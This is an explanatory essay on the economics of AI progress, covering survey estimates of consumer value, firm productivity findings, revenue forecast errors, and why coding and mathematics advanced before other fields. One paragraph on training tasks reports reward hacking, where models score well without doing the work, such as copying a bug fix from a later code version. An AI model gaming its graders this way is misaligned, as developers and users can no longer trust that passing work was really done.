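Multiplying the average by the number of users gives a total value of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Consumers worldwide were expected to spend about $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025. Collis had earlier estimated a value of $97 billion for American users in 2024, when US revenue was about $7 billion. If AI companies charged for twice as much of this value, their consumer revenue would double without any improvement in AI. A price war could reduce revenue even while AI improved.

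The survey also gives a rough way to separate wider use from greater usefulness. The number of users rose by about 17 percent and the average value per user by 27 percent, so about three-fifths of the growth in total value came from people valuing AI more and the rest from new users. People may value the same AI more once they have learned to use it, so the rise in value per user may partly reflect learning rather than progress in AI. The offers were also hypothetical, although any resulting bias probably affected both surveys similarly.

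### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The participants were mainly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers. Central banks helped recruit most of them, which avoids a common problem with paid online surveys, where many respondents only pretend to be executives.

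About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Eighty-nine percent reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25 percent.

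Even the share of firms that use AI is hard to measure. Yotzov and colleagues found that published estimates differ more than tenfold. A US government survey found that 18 percent of businesses used AI in December 2025, while the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 88 percent of organisations used it in at least one part of their business that year. The surveys cover different kinds of firms and define use differently, so a forecaster who compared an old figure from one with a new figure from another could mistake these differences for growth in adoption.

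Other studies have found larger effects on productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found gains that varied by sector. A study of European and American firms from 2019 to 2024, covered in the 2026 review *From the firm- to the application-level*, found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, mostly at large firms. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies that used AI more did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. Outside the technology sector, firms with less productive workers may have had more reason to adopt AI, which would hide some of its benefit.

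### Why small productivity gains prove little

The executives' answers don't show that AI could do little useful work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was about $30 billion, or 0.1 percent of US GDP. Even if American firms had paid all of it and produced three dollars of extra output for each dollar spent, the gain would have been only 0.3 percent of GDP. Few executives could detect a change that small in their own sales.

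Productivity can also stagnate at first because firms have to retrain staff and redesign work before they benefit, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brynjolfsson thinks the United States may now be reaching the rising part of the curve. He estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. The article cautions that the data are noisy and that construction of AI infrastructure could explain much of the economic growth.

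Studies of productivity also take time, and AI changes quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that most have tested tools well behind the best available. In a 2025 METR experiment, for example, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, possibly because they were still learning to use it. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 4 to 20 percent faster, and METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

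A survey that finds no effect on productivity should change a forecast only slightly if the AI ability in question would be new. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can already do some kind of office work. If it can't, a survey will almost certainly find no effect. If it can, but has been able to for only a year, there may still be a 90 percent chance that the survey finds none. Finding no effect should therefore lower the forecaster's estimate only to about 47 percent. If AI would have had the ability for ten years, and the chance of finding no effect were then only 20 percent, the same result should lower the estimate to about 17 percent.

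The same caution applies to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may keep employing human researchers even when AI can match them at the same cost, because adoption is slow or regulators require human staff. Employment figures could then stay the same well after the capability arrives.

### The record of revenue forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI revenue. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 forecasters gave a median prediction of $16 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, they would still have predicted only about $19 billion.

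These forecasters were much better at predicting test scores. They expected AI to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7 percent. Their forecast for a test of machine-learning research was also close, but they underestimated progress in cybersecurity.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months and found a similar pattern for revenue. Even the developers have been too cautious about revenue. *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* (Muppidi) reported that Anthropic's most optimistic forecast in the summer of 2025 was $70 billion in revenue in 2028.

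| Forecast | Predicted revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median in Epoch AI's analysis, three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* scenario, largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Anthropic's most optimistic case, 2028 | $70 billion | $81 billion annualized in November 2026 |
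| Todd, leading developers, end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in late November |

Simple extrapolation did better than most of these forecasts. If the $30 billion at the end of 2025 grew 4.1-fold, the total at the end of 2026 would be $123 billion, close to the late-November total. Todd's own forecast was probably much too high. Because all of these forecasts cover a boom, we can't tell from them how well extrapolation would work once growth slowed.

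The errors also show that revenue follows capability only loosely. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis predicted most of the test scores fairly well but expected about half the actual revenue. Todd cites an assessment that AI has progressed only 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, yet the largest developer's revenue was about 70 percent higher than it predicted. Someone who judged progress by revenue in September 2026 would have concluded that AI was ahead of the scenario when it was behind.

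## Does demand decide which AI capabilities come first?

A single forecast date for "AI" hides large differences between kinds of work. In early 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour. On tasks that involve clicking through ordinary software, they reached that success rate only when the task would take a person a minute or two.

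Technical opportunity probably explains why programming and mathematics came early, because computers can easily check answers in both. Customer demand explains less of that early order, but it increasingly influences which fields developers work on next. Developers also want programming ability for their own research, so it would probably still be among the first capabilities to improve even if customers paid less for it.

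### Two explanations for coding

The demand explanation starts with programmers' high pay, which makes a tool that does part of their work very valuable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investor InterCapital. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* says Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue largely because of its coding tools.

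The supply explanation is that programming was unusually easy to teach to AI models. Programmers had put huge amounts of code on the web, and GPT-3 could write short programs in 2020 even though OpenAI had not specifically trained it to. A computer can also test whether a program works, which makes programming well suited to reinforcement learning.

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, describe the tasks that developers use for this training. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which is usually automatic. For example, the instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests on the result. The model has no success to learn from if every attempt fails, so developers often want tasks that it already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

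More money buys more attempts, but the cost of getting a success rises quickly as successes become rarer. If a model has a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt, 64 attempts give it a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt is 0.1 percent, it needs about 1,300 attempts to have the same chance of at least one success.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that recent major capability gains have come from using more compute for reinforcement learning. If so, fields with automatic graders had a large advantage. But programming had both strong demand and good graders, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

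### Where the explanations disagree

Fields that had only one of these advantages are more informative. The table uses estimates from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which inferred time horizons from public test scores. The columns on demand and checking are rough judgments.

| Field | Customer demand | Automatic checking | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
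| Programming and AI research tasks | High | Often easy | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Contest mathematics | Low | Easy | Roughly 1 to 3 hours | About 3 months |
| Using ordinary software | High | Possible with simulated software | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to programming |
| Driving | High | Slow and costly | Not comparable | About 20 months |

AI models improved at mathematics at least as fast as at programming, even though few customers pay for answers to contest problems. OpenAI trained o1, an early reasoning model, on problems from both fields. Developers may have expected the reasoning skills to carry over to paid work, which could explain why they wanted to teach reasoning but not why they chose mathematics over law. They probably chose mathematics because its answers are easier to check.

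Driving is the opposite case. Companies have spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars, but Tesla's system improved far more slowly than AI did in mathematics. The comparison is rough because METR used a different method for driving. Testing a car on real roads is slow and mistakes can kill people, so a driving system can't learn by making thousands of careless attempts there. Tesla has plenty of driving data, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the slow progress.

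Office work is a much larger market than contest mathematics, but AI's ability to use ordinary software was about two years behind its ability in contest mathematics. On one test of software use, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures examined. But more accurate clicking might not have closed the gap, because models also did poorly on a test that let them read a web page's underlying structure.

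METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it. This counts against the demand explanation, but the evidence is weak because expensive jobs may also be harder, which could hide the effect of any extra effort AI developers put into them.

Despite these differences, Epoch AI found that models' scores on different tests are well correlated, even across fields. Money from coding customers can therefore pay for a general model that is also better at law or medicine. But one field can stay years behind another while both improve, as happened with programming and office software.

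### Law, medicine and the lack of tests

Law and medicine are harder to compare because work that is hard to check automatically is also hard to turn into a test. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The benchmarks favour tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also easy for developers to train models on. The available data may therefore make AI progress look faster and more even than it is across the economy.

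Exams are an exception because a computer can mark the answers. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, although clients pay lawyers for advice rather than exam answers. That AI could pass the exam first fits the supply explanation, but it does little to help predict when AI will be able to manage a client's case.

Such work also depends on background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI with a new hire or outside contractor, not with a professional who knows the organisation well. A model with an eight-hour time horizon may therefore fail at a task that an experienced lawyer finishes much faster because they have known the client for years.

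### Paying to make work checkable

Demand can make a capability easier to develop by creating a reason to fund graders for it. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and the companies that sell them training tasks. Mathematics and coding tasks had come first, but demand was growing for office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said developers focus on what is "valuable" and "quantifiable". Another said mathematics tasks were easy to make but helped less with other abilities, and one person thought demand for them might be shrinking.

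The theory of directed technical change would predict this shift towards larger markets. The prices below, most of them from the interviews, suggest that entering a new field can be cheap.

| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex programming task | $20,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | $2,400 |
| A simple copy of a website for practice | $20,000 |
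| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |

At $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $20 million, and compute would add $24 million. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2026 was about $19 billion, so it could easily afford the $44 million total for any field with a large market.

Quality is harder to buy. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model that has to fix a bug might look up the correction in a later version of the code. A poor grader for legal advice could reward memos that merely look thorough. Interviewees also said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Even in programming, tests can show that code works without showing that it is well designed.

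Nobody has published a good breakdown of this spending by field. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments for reinforcement learning. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use. The difference between these figures doesn't show how much went to other fields, because the first was a possible budget and the second was an investor's estimate of spending on two fields.

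The amount of expert work is clearly large. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, one supplier reports 2.5 million hours in a quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers. A forecaster would learn more from how many of those hours came from doctors, lawyers and programmers.

### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Customer demand could also influence the order of capabilities by taking chips away from research, though most have gone to research so far. Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, with the compute that served customers included in the total. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to R&D, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving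 customers.

Anthropic's usage limits during this year's chip shortage frustrated many customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Anthropic could have eased the limits by moving more chips from research to customers. The six-month total doesn't show whether it moved any as the shortage got worse.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more detailed example. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the compute that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent, but other models' use rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. This suggests that researchers had plenty of unmet demand for compute, although it was only one week and OpenAI may not have been able to use those chips for customers.

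### AI developers as their own customers

Some of that demand is for coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would be more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's research organisation was using the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

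Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of this use at customer prices has recently been doubling about every month. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that internal coding's share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds, and growth that fast can't last long.

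None of this use appears in OpenAI's revenue, but it gives OpenAI a strong reason to improve its coding agents. Suppose programming ability is worth $30 billion a year to a developer in sales and another $30 billion in faster research. If sales halved, the total value would fall by only a quarter. The developer would still want to improve its coding agents, though it would have less money to do so.

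Internal demand therefore weakens the link between what customers want and what developers improve. But internal demand depends partly on competition for those customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale documents as saying that its core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

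Cunningham and colleagues represent this with separate variables for narrow capability in AI research, C₁, and broad economic usefulness, C₂. Better algorithms can improve both, but only C₁ speeds up the search for still better algorithms. With A for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for the rate at which researchers improve it, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating without more outside inputs if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) · ε(C₁, A) > 1

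C₂ does not appear in this condition, so AI research could accelerate even if AI became no more useful to anyone else. Broad capability accelerates too only if the sum still exceeds one after adding a term for how the effect of A on C₂ changes as algorithms improve. That term is negative if better algorithms help less and less with broad capability, for example because developers lack good data on messy real-world work.

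Suppose the original sum is 1.1 and the extra term is −0.3. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, algorithmic efficiency would be growing 26 percent faster and broad capability 37 percent more slowly, though both would still be improving. A forecaster would therefore expect broad abilities too early if they watched only AI research, and would miss the acceleration in algorithmic progress if they watched only the economy.

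Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include other easily checked work, such as mathematics and much of programming. The acceleration could also be brief. If a training process has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI makes one part ten times as efficient, total compute falls only from 100 to 55 units. Further work on that part can never bring the total below 50. AI may improve the parts that researchers can test cheaply, such as running a model faster, long before it improves those that need expensive experiments, such as a model's basic design.

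OpenAI's records fit this pattern so far. Researchers used agents mostly for code and technical help, and very little for high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Progress in a narrow area could still spread to others. An AI researcher might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where examples are scarce and checking results is expensive. The order in which capabilities have arrived so far would then be a poor guide to the order of the rest.

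### Forecasting a particular capability

A forecaster interested in one kind of work should look first at how well current models do it rather than at the size of its market. If a model sometimes succeeds and software can reliably check whether it has succeeded, developers can probably get much of the remaining improvement by spending money on it. Closing a company's monthly accounts may fit, because a grader can compare the result with correct books. Deciding whether the company should enter a new market doesn't fit, because the outcome may take years to emerge and depend on luck.

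How fast AI is improving in a field matters as much as its current level there. If AI's time horizon in some field is 50 times shorter than in programming and doubles every four months, it will reach today's programming level in just under two years. If it doubles every 20 months, as it does in driving, that will take more than nine years.

Demand is most useful for forecasting when developers could train for several kinds of work but haven't yet done so. Purchases of training tasks, or job advertisements for experts to write them, may then show which field will improve next, before the resulting products earn any revenue. Falling sales to hospitals would probably delay medical abilities more than falling sales to software companies would delay programming abilities, because developers would still want AI that programs better for their own use.
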